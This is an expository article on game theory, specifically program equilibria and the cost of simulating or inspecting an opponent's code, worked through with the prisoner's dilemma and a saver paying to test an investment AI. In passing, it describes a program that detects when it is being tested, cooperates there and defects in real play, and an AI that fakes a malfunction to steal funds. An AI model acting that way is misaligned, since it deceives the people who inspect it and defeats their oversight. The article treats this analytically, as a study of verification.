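# Costly and partial simulation of opponents in games between programs that can read each other's code

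## Programs that can run each other before they act

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that chooses the player's move and may read the other players' programs first. A program can also simulate an opponent by running the opponent's code to learn what the opponent will do, and then choose its own move based on the result. Economists and computer scientists have studied these games since the 1980s, chiefly because players who act through readable programs can cooperate where players who simply pick a move cannot. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) lists AI agents, smart contracts and institutions with open rules among the things that program games can model.

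Most of this work assumes that a player can simulate the opponent's program completely and for free. In practice, a simulation can require money or computing time, or show only part of the other program. A player then has reason to simulate less often, and an opponent may be able to cheat.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A normal-form game has a set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each either cooperate or defect. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described a simple version to Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Each player can cooperate by raising the other's payoff by 3 or defect by raising their own by 1. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both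 defect, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4.

| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The usual letters for the payoffs are T for the temptation to defect alone (4), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any game whose payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

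A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the other player. A player may use a mixed strategy, which picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Players then compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by those probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

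Suppose the other player cooperates with probability y. Cooperating then earns 3y on average, and defecting earns 4y + (1 − y) = 3y + 1. Defecting always earns 1 more, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, where each player earns 1. Both would prefer mutual cooperation, where each earns 3.

### Threats written into code

This result changes when players submit programs. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines two programmers who share a computer and must each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Each wants to use the other's space while keeping their own closed. Each writes a program to make the decision, and the computer runs both. Tennenholtz proposes that both submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. This relies on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions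 and a file that another program can read and compare.

If both programmers submit the rule, the two texts match and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, so that every program ends and produces a move. The rule is older than the term "program equilibrium". *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits it to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

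The rule works because a submitted program is a commitment, a choice of strategy that the player cannot revise later and that the other player takes as given. Without programs, a player can announce "I will cooperate if you do", but the announcement is not binding, and defection still yields a payoff 1 higher when it is time to move.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the code needs to bind a player to cooperate, because a player free to choose would defect against a cooperator to earn 4 instead of 3. It doesn't need to bind the player to retaliate, which here means making a move that leaves a defector with less than cooperation would have brought. Defecting against a defector already earns the retaliator 1 instead of 0. In other games, where punishing also hurts the punisher, the code binds the player to the threat too.

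Tennenholtz's general result covers those games. Each player has a floor, the most that player can secure when all the others do their worst, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome that the players' strategies, including mixed ones, can bring about, as long as every player gets at least their floor. The proof uses programs that play the agreed strategies against copies of themselves and hold any single deviator to the floor. The outcome need not be fair. In Oesterheld's example, from the interview with Filan, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.4, but the first would get at most 1 by switching to any other program.

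People make conditional commitments without computers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an economics paper on commitment devices, cites sellers' promises to match a competitor's price and legal contracts, which bind each party only if the other is bound. Oesterheld adds public policies such as a government's refusal to negotiate with terrorists.

The copy-checking rule fails when two programs do the same thing but their texts differ. An extra space in one program makes both players defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a single comment that has no effect on what the program does. A programmer who writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" expresses the same intention, but the program still fails the test. Players can avoid the problem by agreeing on an exact text beforehand, but players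 who write their programs separately are very unlikely to match character for character.

### Running the opponent

The second approach judges a program by its behaviour, so differences in spaces and comments no longer matter. The simulator, the player who may run the other's program, submits a program that runs the opponent's code with its own code as the input and copies the result, whether cooperation or defection. Against this program, the simulated player in effect chooses between a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Oesterheld points out that this program works well if one player submits first and the other then chooses a reply.

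A program that chooses its move by running its opponent's program fails when both players submit it. Program A runs program B, which runs a new copy of A, which runs a new copy of B, and so on without end, so no copy ever returns a move. Tennenholtz's ban on loops prevents this regress, but it also rules out most of what programs can do.

A program can avoid the regress by trying to prove what its opponent will do instead of running it. It cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the opponent cooperates with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other, by Löb's theorem in logic. But Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, whereas anyone who has the network can run it.

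*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) lets programs run each other without an endless regress. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with its own code as input, and copies the resulting move. When two copies meet, A may run B, which may run A again, but each run has a chance ε of cooperating without running anything further. Eventually one does, and each level above copies that cooperation, so both players always cooperate. The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and afterwards repeats the opponent's last move, with nested runs in place of rounds.

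How large may ε be? Suppose the opponent submits some program that cooperates with probability x when it faces this one. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. In the version of the game where each player gives 3 or keeps 1, the opponent expects 1 − x from its own choice and three times that probability from the other side. The total is

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x.

The opponent's expected payoff rises with x as long as ε is below 2/3, so its best reply is to always cooperate, which earns 3. Always defecting earns 1 + 3ε. The two payoffs are equal at ε = 2/3, which matches the limit in Oesterheld's 2022 note. The value of ε also determines the average length of the chain of runs, which is (1 − ε)/ε.

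| Chance of cooperating outright (ε) | Average number of nested runs | Payoff to a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3.00 |

The program cooperates with more kinds of opponent than the copy-checker does. The 2022 note shows that it also cooperates with several kinds of proof-searching program, and that each such pairing is an equilibrium, with a mild condition on ε for one of them. But with three players, each run must simulate two opponents, so it starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. When ε is below one half, that is more than one, so the tree of runs, which Cooper and colleagues call "a hydra of simulations", can grow without end.

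### What a look at the opponent costs

The middle column of that table doesn't matter if running code is free. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, observe that research on program equilibrium nearly always assumes it is, with one exception, a model by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that penalizes computing time. The research also tends to assume that the whole program is visible. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call this a strong assumption, and it fails for several ordinary reasons.

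The most obvious drawback of simulating an opponent is the computing time. With ε at 0.01, Oesterheld's program starts a chain of 99 runs on average to choose one move, and each run includes whatever else the two programs compute. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) uses chess as an example. If each step of computation reduces the payoff by even a trillionth, a player who searches the whole game tree ends up worse off than one who resigns at once. In a prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs that Filan took part in, a program that ran too long faced disqualification. Many entrants did not run their opponents and only searched the opponent's text for a phrase that signalled cooperation.

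Someone may also have to pay people to test the other program. In the main example of Kovařík and colleagues, a saver pays a programmer $7,000 to test an investment company's AI before trusting it with her money.

Players often don't have access to each other's code. Oesterheld says in the interview that firms that trade against each other don't want to show rivals how their trading programs work. Kovařík and colleagues add that a player may want to protect trade secrets, may hand over fake code, or may change the code after sharing it. Partial access is also common. Duclaux and colleagues give examples in which outsiders can query a deployed AI model without seeing its parameters, or know only which company built it.

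Even full access to the opponent's program may not reveal its move. If the program flips a coin when it acts, running it in advance shows the result of one flip, while the real move depends on another. This does no harm to Oesterheld's program in the prisoner's dilemma, because only the probability x enters the calculation above. It matters a good deal to a saver who wants to hand over her money only if the other side will actually cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues assume for most of their results that a run also predicts random draws, and they acknowledge that this assumption will not suit every setting.

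A capable program might also recognise when it is running inside a test, and could then cooperate in every test and defect in the real game. Against Oesterheld's program, it would get a payoff of 4 every time.

Deterrence may be possible despite these obstacles, because it requires surprisingly little inspection. Let the checking rate q be the probability that a player simulates the other before acting. Oesterheld's program has q = 1 − ε and defects whenever its simulation shows defection. An opponent that always defects against it expects a payoff of 4 − 3q, which is no better than the 3 from cooperation once q reaches 1/3. In general, the checking rate must be at least (T − R)/(T − P) to remove the gain from defecting.

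Suppose two copies of Oesterheld's program meet, and each simulation costs the player who runs it an amount c, in the same units as the payoffs. Both programs always cooperate, so each player could have predicted the result of every simulation. A player who instead submits a program that cooperates without simulating still gets 3 and avoids the cost. Any positive c therefore breaks the equilibrium, since a threat of retaliation that deters all defection means that simulating never detects one. Once one player has stopped simulating, the other can earn 4 by defecting.

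A workable arrangement must give the simulator a reason to keep checking, commit it in advance to a checking rate, or make the checks take little enough computation to build into the program. If a run shows only part of the opponent's program, the arrangement must also ensure that the opponent cannot profit by defecting in the hidden part.

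## A saver who can pay to test an investment program

When runs cost money, two copies of Oesterheld's program have no reason to keep simulating each other. Kovařík and colleagues study a simulator who has made no commitment in advance and chooses whether to pay for a run. Simulation still happens in their model, but only because the simulated player sometimes defects.

### Bobble's offer

In their main example, a saver called Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI program that would invest the money. If the program cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the program to defect, in which case it pretends to malfunction and siphons off the whole $150,000. Alice can also walk out and leave her money in the bank. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs are:

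| Payoffs (Alice, Bobble) | Program cooperates | Program defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, Alice isn't tempted to cheat. She would gladly trust a program that cooperates, and her only difficulty is that she doesn't know whether Bobble's program does.

Let d be the probability that the program defects. Trusting it earns Alice an average of 25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d, which is positive only when d is below 1/5. But if there is any chance that Alice will trust the program, Bobble earns six times as much by defecting as by cooperating, so it always defects. In every Nash equilibrium, Alice therefore walks out, Bobble defects with a probability of at least 1/5, and both earn nothing.

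Bobble loses business this way, so it shares part of the program's source code. Alice can now pay a programmer $7,000 to run the program in a sealed-off test environment and learn whether it will cooperate. If it will, she trusts it, and if it won't, she walks out. This gives her a third option:

| Payoffs (Alice, Bobble) | Program cooperates | Program defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice simulates, then decides** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

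### Why Alice can neither always test nor always trust

If Alice always simulates, she catches every defecting program, so Bobble earns nothing by defecting and $25,000 by cooperating. Bobble therefore always cooperates. But then Alice already knows the result of each $7,000 test, and she would earn $25,000 instead of $18,000 by skipping it.

If Alice always trusts the program without simulating it, Bobble defects, because it can then take 150 instead of 25, and she loses her savings. In equilibrium, Alice can neither always simulate nor always trust blindly. If the two players are to do business at all, both must randomize.

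### How often she tests and how often it defects

A player is willing to mix two moves only if both earn the same on average, since otherwise the player would always use the better one. This gives one equation for each player, and each equation determines how often the other player makes each move.

Let q be Alice's checking rate, and suppose she trusts the program blindly the rest of the time. If Bobble cooperates, it earns 25 whether or not she looks. If it defects, it earns 150 when she doesn't look and 0 when she does. Bobble is therefore willing to mix when

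25 = 150(1 − q),

which gives q = 5/6.

Alice earns 25 − 125d from blind trust. Simulating earns her 25 whenever the program cooperates, minus the fee of 7 in every case, which comes to 18 − 25d. She is willing to mix when

25 − 125d = 18 − 25d,

which gives d = 7/100. At that rate she earns 16.25 with either move, which is better than walking out, and Bobble earns 25.

| What happens | How often | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
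|---|---|---|---|
| Alice simulates, sees cooperation and trusts | 77.5% | 18 | 25 |
| Alice simulates, sees defection and walks out | 5.8% | −7 | 0 |
| Alice trusts blindly and the program cooperates | 15.5% | 25 | 25 |
| Alice trusts blindly and the program defects | 1.2% | −100 | 150 |

Together the two players earn 41.25, compared with the 50 they would share if Alice could rely on Bobble. Most of the gap, about 5.8, is the average amount Alice pays the programmer. The other 2.9 is profit lost when a test exposes a defecting program and Alice walks out. Theft doesn't widen the gap, because it only moves money from Alice to Bobble. Bobble earns as much as it would if it always cooperated and Alice always trusted it, so Alice bears the whole loss.

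Alice's checking rate of 5/6 equals the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) that removed the gain from defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Bobble's temptation is 150, reward 25 and punishment 0, so the formula gives 125/150. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player bound by its own code could check at any rate above the threshold, but Alice cannot stay above 5/6, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she would have no reason to pay for a run.

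Neither player gains by keeping to these exact rates. When Bobble defects 7 percent of the time, Alice earns 16.25 whether she always simulates, never does, or does so five times in six. The rates hold because of how the other player would respond to a change. If Bobble defected more often, Alice would earn more by simulating than by trusting it blindly, so she would simulate every time. If it defected less often, she would stop simulating, and defecting would become profitable again.

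### The equilibrium in which she walks out

Alice may not test the program even when she can. Suppose she expects it to defect and walks out. Bobble then earns 0 whatever its program would have done, so it has no reason to change the program. Alice has no reason to change her plan either, because testing a program that is certain to defect would cost her 7 and only confirm what she expected.

Alice walks out whenever she expects the program to defect at least 72 percent of the time, so Bobble does not have to defect all the time for this equilibrium to hold. If the program defects with probability d, simulating it earns her 18 − 25d, which is 0 when d is 0.72, and trusting it earns even less at that rate. Both players earn 0, compared with 16.25 and 25 in the equilibrium with testing.

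Neither player can escape this outcome alone. If Bobble switches to a program that cooperates, Alice still doesn't invest, because she hasn't tested it. If Alice pays for a test, she finds a defecting program most of the time. The test is worth its price only if she expects at least a 28 percent chance of cooperation, and sharing the source code does not by itself give her that expectation.

### What the test is worth to her

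The value of information explains both equilibria. It is the simulator's average payoff, before the cost of simulating, if she chooses after seeing the other player's move, minus the best average payoff she can get without seeing it. If Alice sees the program's move, she earns 25 when it cooperates and 0 when it defects, so she averages 25(1 − d). If she doesn't, she either trusts the program or walks out, whichever has the higher average payoff.

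| Chance of defection (d) | Payoff when she sees the move | Best payoff without seeing it | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 (trust) | 0 |
| 0.07 | 23.25 | 16.25 (trust) | 7 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 0 (either) | 20 |
| 0.72 | 7 | 0 (walk out) | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 (walk out) | 0 |

The test is worth nothing to Alice when she is certain what the program will do, and it is worth the most at d = 1/5, where she is indifferent between trusting the program and walking out. Below 1/5 she would trust the program without a test, so the test is worth 100d because it saves her from losing 100 whenever the program defects. Above 1/5 she would otherwise walk out, so the test is worth 25(1 − d) because it lets her gain 25 whenever the program cooperates.

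Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium where the simulator sometimes simulates and sometimes doesn't, the value of information must equal the simulation cost c. Simulating earns the best payoff available without simulating, plus the value of information, minus c. The simulator would therefore do better by never simulating if the value of information were below c, and by always simulating if it were above c.

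With c at 7, the condition holds at d = 0.07 and d = 0.72, but only the lower rate supports an equilibrium with testing. At 0.72, Alice would mix between simulating and walking out. Bobble earns nothing from her when she walks out, so any chance of a simulation would make it prefer to cooperate. Alice therefore never simulates at the higher rate, which is the lowest defection rate at which she is willing to walk out.

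### Cheaper tests, but no more of them

Alice does not test more often when testing is cheaper. If the fee is c instead of 7, Bobble's equation is still 25 = 150(1 − q), because Alice pays the fee, so her checking rate stays at 5/6. Alice's equation becomes 25 − 125d = 25 − 25d − c, which gives d = c/100, and her payoff is 25 − 1.25c.

| Cost of a run (c) | Checking rate | Defection rate | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
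|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 5/6 | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
| 20 | 5/6 | 20% | 0 | 25 |

When the test gets cheaper, Bobble defects less often, but Alice doesn't test more often. A cheap test is worth buying even if it rarely finds anything, so a small amount of defection is enough to keep Alice testing. If she tested more, Bobble would stop defecting altogether, and even a cheap test would be a waste of money.

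At c = 20 the defection rate reaches 1/5, and Alice earns nothing from dealing with Bobble. Above that cost, the equilibrium with testing disappears, because testing is never worth more than 20 to her, whatever the defection rate. She walks out, as she did before Bobble shared any code. Kovařík and colleagues also give a general ceiling on the cost at which anyone would simulate, which is the simulator's highest possible payoff minus the payoff the simulator can guarantee. For Alice this ceiling is 25 − 0 = 25, somewhat above the true limit of 20.

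Alice's testing rate changes with the cost of a test only in jumps. If someone paid her to run tests, she would run one every time, and Bobble would always cooperate. When a test costs between 0 and 20, she runs one five times in six, and above 20 she runs none. Kovařík and colleagues prove that a similar pattern holds in every two-player game with a finite number of actions. Such a game has a finite number of threshold costs, and between neighbouring thresholds the simulator's equilibrium strategy can stay the same while the simulated player's strategy changes linearly with the cost.

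How often Alice needs to test depends on how much Bobble gains by defecting. If a theft brought it 50 instead of 150, she would need to test only half the time. Bobble earns 25 whenever a test costs less than 20, so below that cost it has little reason to make its program easier to test. Alice, however, gains an average of $1.25 from each dollar off the price. About 83 cents of that is saved fees, and the rest is joint profit that would have been lost to exposed defections.

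Cheaper tests also make the equilibrium in which Alice walks out harder to sustain, though they never remove it. To keep her away, Bobble must defect at least 72 percent of the time when a test costs 7, and at least 96 percent of the time when it costs 1. If Bobble is certain to defect, Alice stays away even when tests are free. With free tests, though, any chance that Bobble cooperates by accident would make her test.

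### What the result depends on

The example depends on several assumptions, most obviously that only Alice can simulate. If Bobble could predict when she would test it, it would defect whenever she didn't, and she would lose 100 every time she trusted it without testing. Her rate of 5/6 deters Bobble only because it cannot predict her choice on a given day.

Kovařík and colleagues also assume that a run is perfectly accurate. Suppose instead that a test catches a defecting program with probability a, and otherwise shows it cooperating. If Alice tests at rate q, defection earns Bobble 150(1 − aq), so she must test at a rate of 5/6 divided by a. If the test catches 90 percent of defecting programs, she must test about 93 percent of the time. If it catches fewer than 5/6 of them, Bobble prefers to defect even when she tests every time.

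The run must also predict the result of any random draw. Bobble can ensure this by making the draw before it delivers the program, so that Alice receives a program that is certain either to cooperate or to defect.

The program must also be unable to detect the test, or at least unable to react to it. Kovařík and colleagues expect this condition to become harder to meet as situations grow more complicated and AI agents more capable.

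Alice always does what is best for her after seeing the result, so the worst she ever does to a defecting company is walk out. She cannot deter defection with threats she would not want to carry out. Suppose she could expose Bobble publicly, at a small cost to herself and a loss of 100 to the company. Exposure would gain her nothing once she had caught the program, so in the model she would walk out quietly, and Bobble would know it. If she could commit in advance to exposing the company, defection would earn it 150(1 − q) − 100q, and a checking rate of 1/2 would be enough to deter defection.

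Even then, Bobble would defect about 7 percent of the time, because Alice's payoffs determine that rate, and Alice would earn about the same as before. To do better, she would also have to commit to how often she tests. If she made a public, binding promise to test slightly more than 5/6 of the time, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would earn about 19.2 instead of 16.25.

### Followers who pay to see a leader's move

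Economists had studied nearly the same problem, without programs, two decades earlier. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader moves first, and a follower sees the move and responds. The value of commitment is how much more the leader earns this way than if both had moved at once. Bobble is the leader in Alice's game, and its value of commitment is 25. If Alice could see its move for free, it would cooperate and earn 25. If she couldn't see its move at all, she would walk out and it would earn 0.

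Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied a game in which the follower can pay to see the leader's move perfectly and otherwise learns nothing about it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) summarise the findings in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*. In every equilibrium in which neither player randomises, the leader loses the entire value of commitment, however small the cost. But when the cost is low enough, there is also a mixed equilibrium that preserves all of that value.

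*The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) gives a short proof of the negative half. In an equilibrium, the follower's expectation about the leader is correct. If the leader makes one particular move for certain, the follower already knows it and gains nothing by paying to see it, so the follower never pays. The leader then knows that the follower cannot react to the actual move, and the two are in effect moving at the same time.

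Both halves can be worked out in an example that Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer use for a related purpose. Two firms sell the same product. The leader chooses between a normal and a large output, and the follower between a normal and a small one.

| Payoffs (leader, follower) | Follower: normal output | Follower: small output |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: normal output** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **Leader: large output** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

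If the firms choose at the same time, the leader earns more from a normal output whatever the follower does. The follower also chooses a normal output, and each earns 6. If the follower sees the leader's choice for free, the leader does better by choosing a large output, because the follower then cuts back. The leader earns 7, so the value of commitment is 1.

Now suppose the follower can pay a small cost ε to see the leader's output. If the leader is certain to choose a large output, the follower cuts its own output without looking. The leader could then secretly choose a normal output and earn 10, so this is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one where each firm earns 6.

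In the mixed equilibrium that restores the leader's advantage, the follower looks with probability 3/4 and otherwise cuts back without looking. A normal output then earns the leader 6 with probability 3/4 and 10 with probability 1/4, for an average of 7, which is also what a large output earns. The leader chooses a normal output with probability ε/2, just enough to make looking worth its cost. As in Alice's game, how often the follower looks does not depend on the cost, while how often the leader deviates is proportional to it. This equilibrium exists until ε reaches 2/3.

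The follower earns 2 + ε in this equilibrium, so, unlike Alice, it gains when the cost of looking rises, because the leader then has to choose the normal output more often. In a second mixed equilibrium, the follower looks two-thirds of the time and otherwise produces the normal output, and the leader earns only 6. A low cost of looking therefore makes it possible to preserve the value of commitment, but doesn't guarantee that the players will reach the equilibrium that preserves it.

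In Vardy's model the follower decides whether to pay after the leader has moved, while Alice could also decide before Bobble writes its program. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that this difference in timing doesn't matter as long as the leader doesn't see the follower's decision.

### When randomising doesn't help, and when it isn't needed

Mixing preserves the value of commitment only if the leader is willing to mix. Morgan and Várdy study contests, such as two pressure groups lobbying for the same law, in which each side can choose any level of effort. For any effort it expects from the other, each side has a single best level of its own. The leader would always shift to that level instead of mixing. The follower knows this level and never pays to look, so any positive cost of looking removes all the value of commitment. Bobble can mix because its two options are far enough apart that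 it can find them equally good. If a company could fine-tune how much it took and had a single best amount in every situation, Alice might not keep testing.

Morgan and Várdy find a different outcome in tournaments, their word for competitions in which the follower can pay to see the result of the leader's effort, such as the length of a long jump. Luck affects the result, so the follower learns something from looking even when it knows exactly how hard the leader tried. If the cost of looking is small enough, the leader keeps the whole value of commitment and nobody has to randomise.

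Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that this kind of uncertainty is normal, because people may have doubts about someone else's preferences, beliefs or good sense, and so are almost never certain how that person will behave. A follower with even slight doubts can gain from looking at the leader's move, which gives the leader a reason to influence what the follower sees. They consider the result that a tiny cost destroys commitment fragile, because it requires the follower to be completely certain about a move it hasn't seen.

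To see how such doubts would change Alice's game, suppose that one program in ten steals her money because of a fault that Bobble did not intend and cannot find. If Bobble otherwise cooperates, the information from a test is worth at least 10 to her, more than the 7 that the test costs. She therefore tests every time, Bobble never defects on purpose, and she averages 15.5. Without the faults, she would have reason to test only if Bobble sometimes defected on purpose.

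The presence of some honest companies can rule out the equilibrium in which the saver walks out. That equilibrium requires her to expect defection at least 72 percent of the time. If more than 28 percent of companies are honest whatever their incentives, and she can't tell which, that expectation cannot be correct, and testing is better than walking out even if every other company defects. A cheaper test lowers the required share of honest companies, to 4 percent when a test costs 1.

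However, a slight doubt about the program is not always enough to make Alice pay for a test, because a higher fee requires a greater doubt. If a test costs 7 and the program has a one in a hundred chance of being faulty, that chance makes the test worth only 1 to her, so it alone would not lead her to pay.

Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that in many standard market games with fully rational players, if the follower must pay a small cost to see the leader's move, payoffs are the same as if the move were invisible. The leader's advantage also returns under weaker assumptions about rationality, in models such as quantal-response equilibrium, where players make mistakes but make the more harmful ones less often. Because the leader sometimes makes mistakes, the follower can learn something by looking.

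In an earlier laboratory experiment by the same two economists, reported by Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, leaders kept the value of commitment when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive. This agrees with the mixed equilibrium, but it doesn't establish that the participants were carefully randomising, because followers who just distrusted the leader would also have paid to look when it was cheap.

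## Which games paid simulation improves and which it worsens

Alice and Bobble both gain when she can pay for a test. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation also benefits both players in a large class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. They also give examples in which it helps one player at the other's expense, and others in which it leaves both worse off. To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask what the simulated player would do if the other player were certain to simulate them.

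### Games in which only trust is missing

Suppose the simulated player has to choose one move that the other player sees before choosing their own, like the leader in a Stackelberg game. In Alice's game, Bobble would then cooperate and each player would earn 25. A game is a generalised trust game if this outcome gives both players strictly more than any Nash equilibrium of the original game. Alice's game qualifies because both players earn nothing in its original equilibria.

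Simulation does not improve the prisoner's dilemma. A simulator who always plays her best reply defects whether she sees cooperation or defection, so the value of information is 0 and she never simulates. The simulated player gains nothing by visibly cooperating, and both players earn 1, as they would without simulation. Oesterheld's program can deter defection in this game only because its code commits it to answer cooperation with cooperation.

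Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the cost of simulation is low enough, a generalised trust game gains an equilibrium in which the simulator sometimes simulates and both players earn strictly more than in any equilibrium of the game without simulation. The proof assumes that if the simulator has two equally good replies to a move, the simulated player earns the same from both.

The proof starts from a baseline, which is the simulated player's best move when the simulator can see it, together with the simulator's best reply. In Alice's game, this is cooperation and trust. The baseline cannot be an equilibrium of the original game, since it would then have to be strictly better than itself. The simulator is already making her best reply, so the simulated player must be able to gain by deviating. Deviating helps only if the simulator doesn't simulate, because the baseline move is the best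 one when she does.

Let G be what the simulated player gains from a deviation that the simulator misses, and L what that player loses if she looks. As in Alice's game, the checking rate must leave that player indifferent, so it is

q = G/(G + L).

For Bobble, G is 125 and L is 25. If the simulator loses M when it misses a deviation, the deviation rate is c/M. As c falls towards 0, deviations become rare and both players' payoffs approach the baseline, which both prefer to every equilibrium of the original game.

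If a simulated player has several ways to deviate, the simulator must check often enough to deter the one with the highest ratio of G to L. Suppose Bobble could also take 100 instead of the whole 150. This smaller theft has a G of 75, so a checking rate of 3/4 would deter it. The larger theft requires a rate of 5/6. At that rate, the smaller theft earns Bobble less than 17 on average, so Bobble never tries it.

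The simulator may also need to coordinate with the program. In another version of the game, Bobble has two incompatible ways to cooperate, and Alice must choose the matching one. Each player gains 25 if they match and loses 999 if they don't. If Bobble picks either way with equal probability, trusting without simulating is too risky, so Alice simulates every time as long as the fee is below 25. Bobble never defects, because she would always catch it. With a fee of 7 she earns 18, compared with 16.25 in the original game, where she simulated only because Bobble sometimes stole.

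### How the equilibria change with the cost

In every finite two-player game, as in Alice's, the simulator's strategy can stay constant between neighbouring threshold costs, which Kovařík and colleagues call breakpoints, while the simulated player's strategy changes linearly with the cost. Only the simulator pays this cost, so only the simulated player has to adjust, to keep the simulator willing to simulate. The simulated player's payoff stays constant between neighbouring breakpoints.

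Breakpoints also mark the simulation costs at which the original game's equilibria return. An equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when simulation is available if simulating costs at least as much as the simulator would gain from the information. Equilibria in which neither player randomises remain at any non-negative cost, because the simulator already knows what the other player will do.

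For example, two friends want to meet at one of three cafés, and one of them can pay to simulate the other. Meeting is worth 3, 6 or 12 to her, depending on the café, and missing each other is worth nothing. In one equilibrium, her friend goes to the first café with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3, so she earns an average of 2 at either. Knowing where her friend was going would raise this to 4, so this equilibrium exists only if simulating her friend costs at least 2.

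The game has a similar equilibrium for every group of two or more cafés. The other equilibria return at costs of 2.4, about 3.43 and 4. Ten cafés form 1,013 such groups, and each group usually has its own breakpoint, so the number of breakpoints can grow exponentially with the number of moves.

The equilibria are simpler when c, the cost of simulating, is extreme. If c is negative, so that the simulator is paid to simulate, she always does, and the simulated player in effect moves first, with the simulator seeing the move before she chooses her own. Paying her more raises her payoff but changes nothing else. If simulating costs more than it could ever be worth, she never does it, and the players play the original game.

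### When one player's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of an unfair guessing game in which each player picks a whole number from 1 to N. If the numbers match, the simulated player pays the simulator 1, and otherwise the simulator pays the simulated player 1. When N is 10, the simulator guesses correctly one time in ten and loses 0.8 on average.

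A player who pays c to simulate her opponent wins every time and earns 1 − c, which is better than guessing as long as c is less than 1.8. If c is 1, she always simulates and breaks even, while the simulated player loses 1 instead of winning 0.8. Their payoffs then add up to −1 instead of 0, because the simulator spends 1 on a run that only transfers money between the players.

In every zero-sum game, at any cost of simulation, the option to simulate leaves the simulator with at least as high a payoff as before and the simulated player with no higher a payoff. The simulator can always choose not to simulate, and when she does simulate, her best reply is also the one that hurts the other player most. The simulated player therefore has good reason to keep the program private.

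### When looking hurts the player who looks

The ability to look can also harm the simulator, even if looking is free and she doesn't have to do it. In the commitment game, the payoffs are:

| Payoffs (simulator, simulated player) | Simulated player: left | Simulated player: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator: up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator: down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the simulated player does better with left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator chooses down. She earns 2 and the simulated player earns 1. If the simulator saw the simulated player's choice before making her own, the simulated player would do better with right, because the simulator would respond with up. The simulated player would then earn 2 and the simulator only 1. The simulator would be in the same position as the firm that saw its competitor's large output and cut back its own.

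For any simulation cost c between 0 and 2/3, the original equilibrium survives, but simulation adds two others. In the first, the simulator simulates with probability 1/2 and otherwise chooses up, the simulated player chooses left with probability c/2, and the simulator earns 1 − c/2. In the second, the simulator simulates with probability 1/2 and otherwise chooses down. The simulated player chooses right with probability c, because he gains if she simulates and switches to up, and the simulator earns 2 − 2c. In both, she earns less than the 2 she gets in the original equilibrium.

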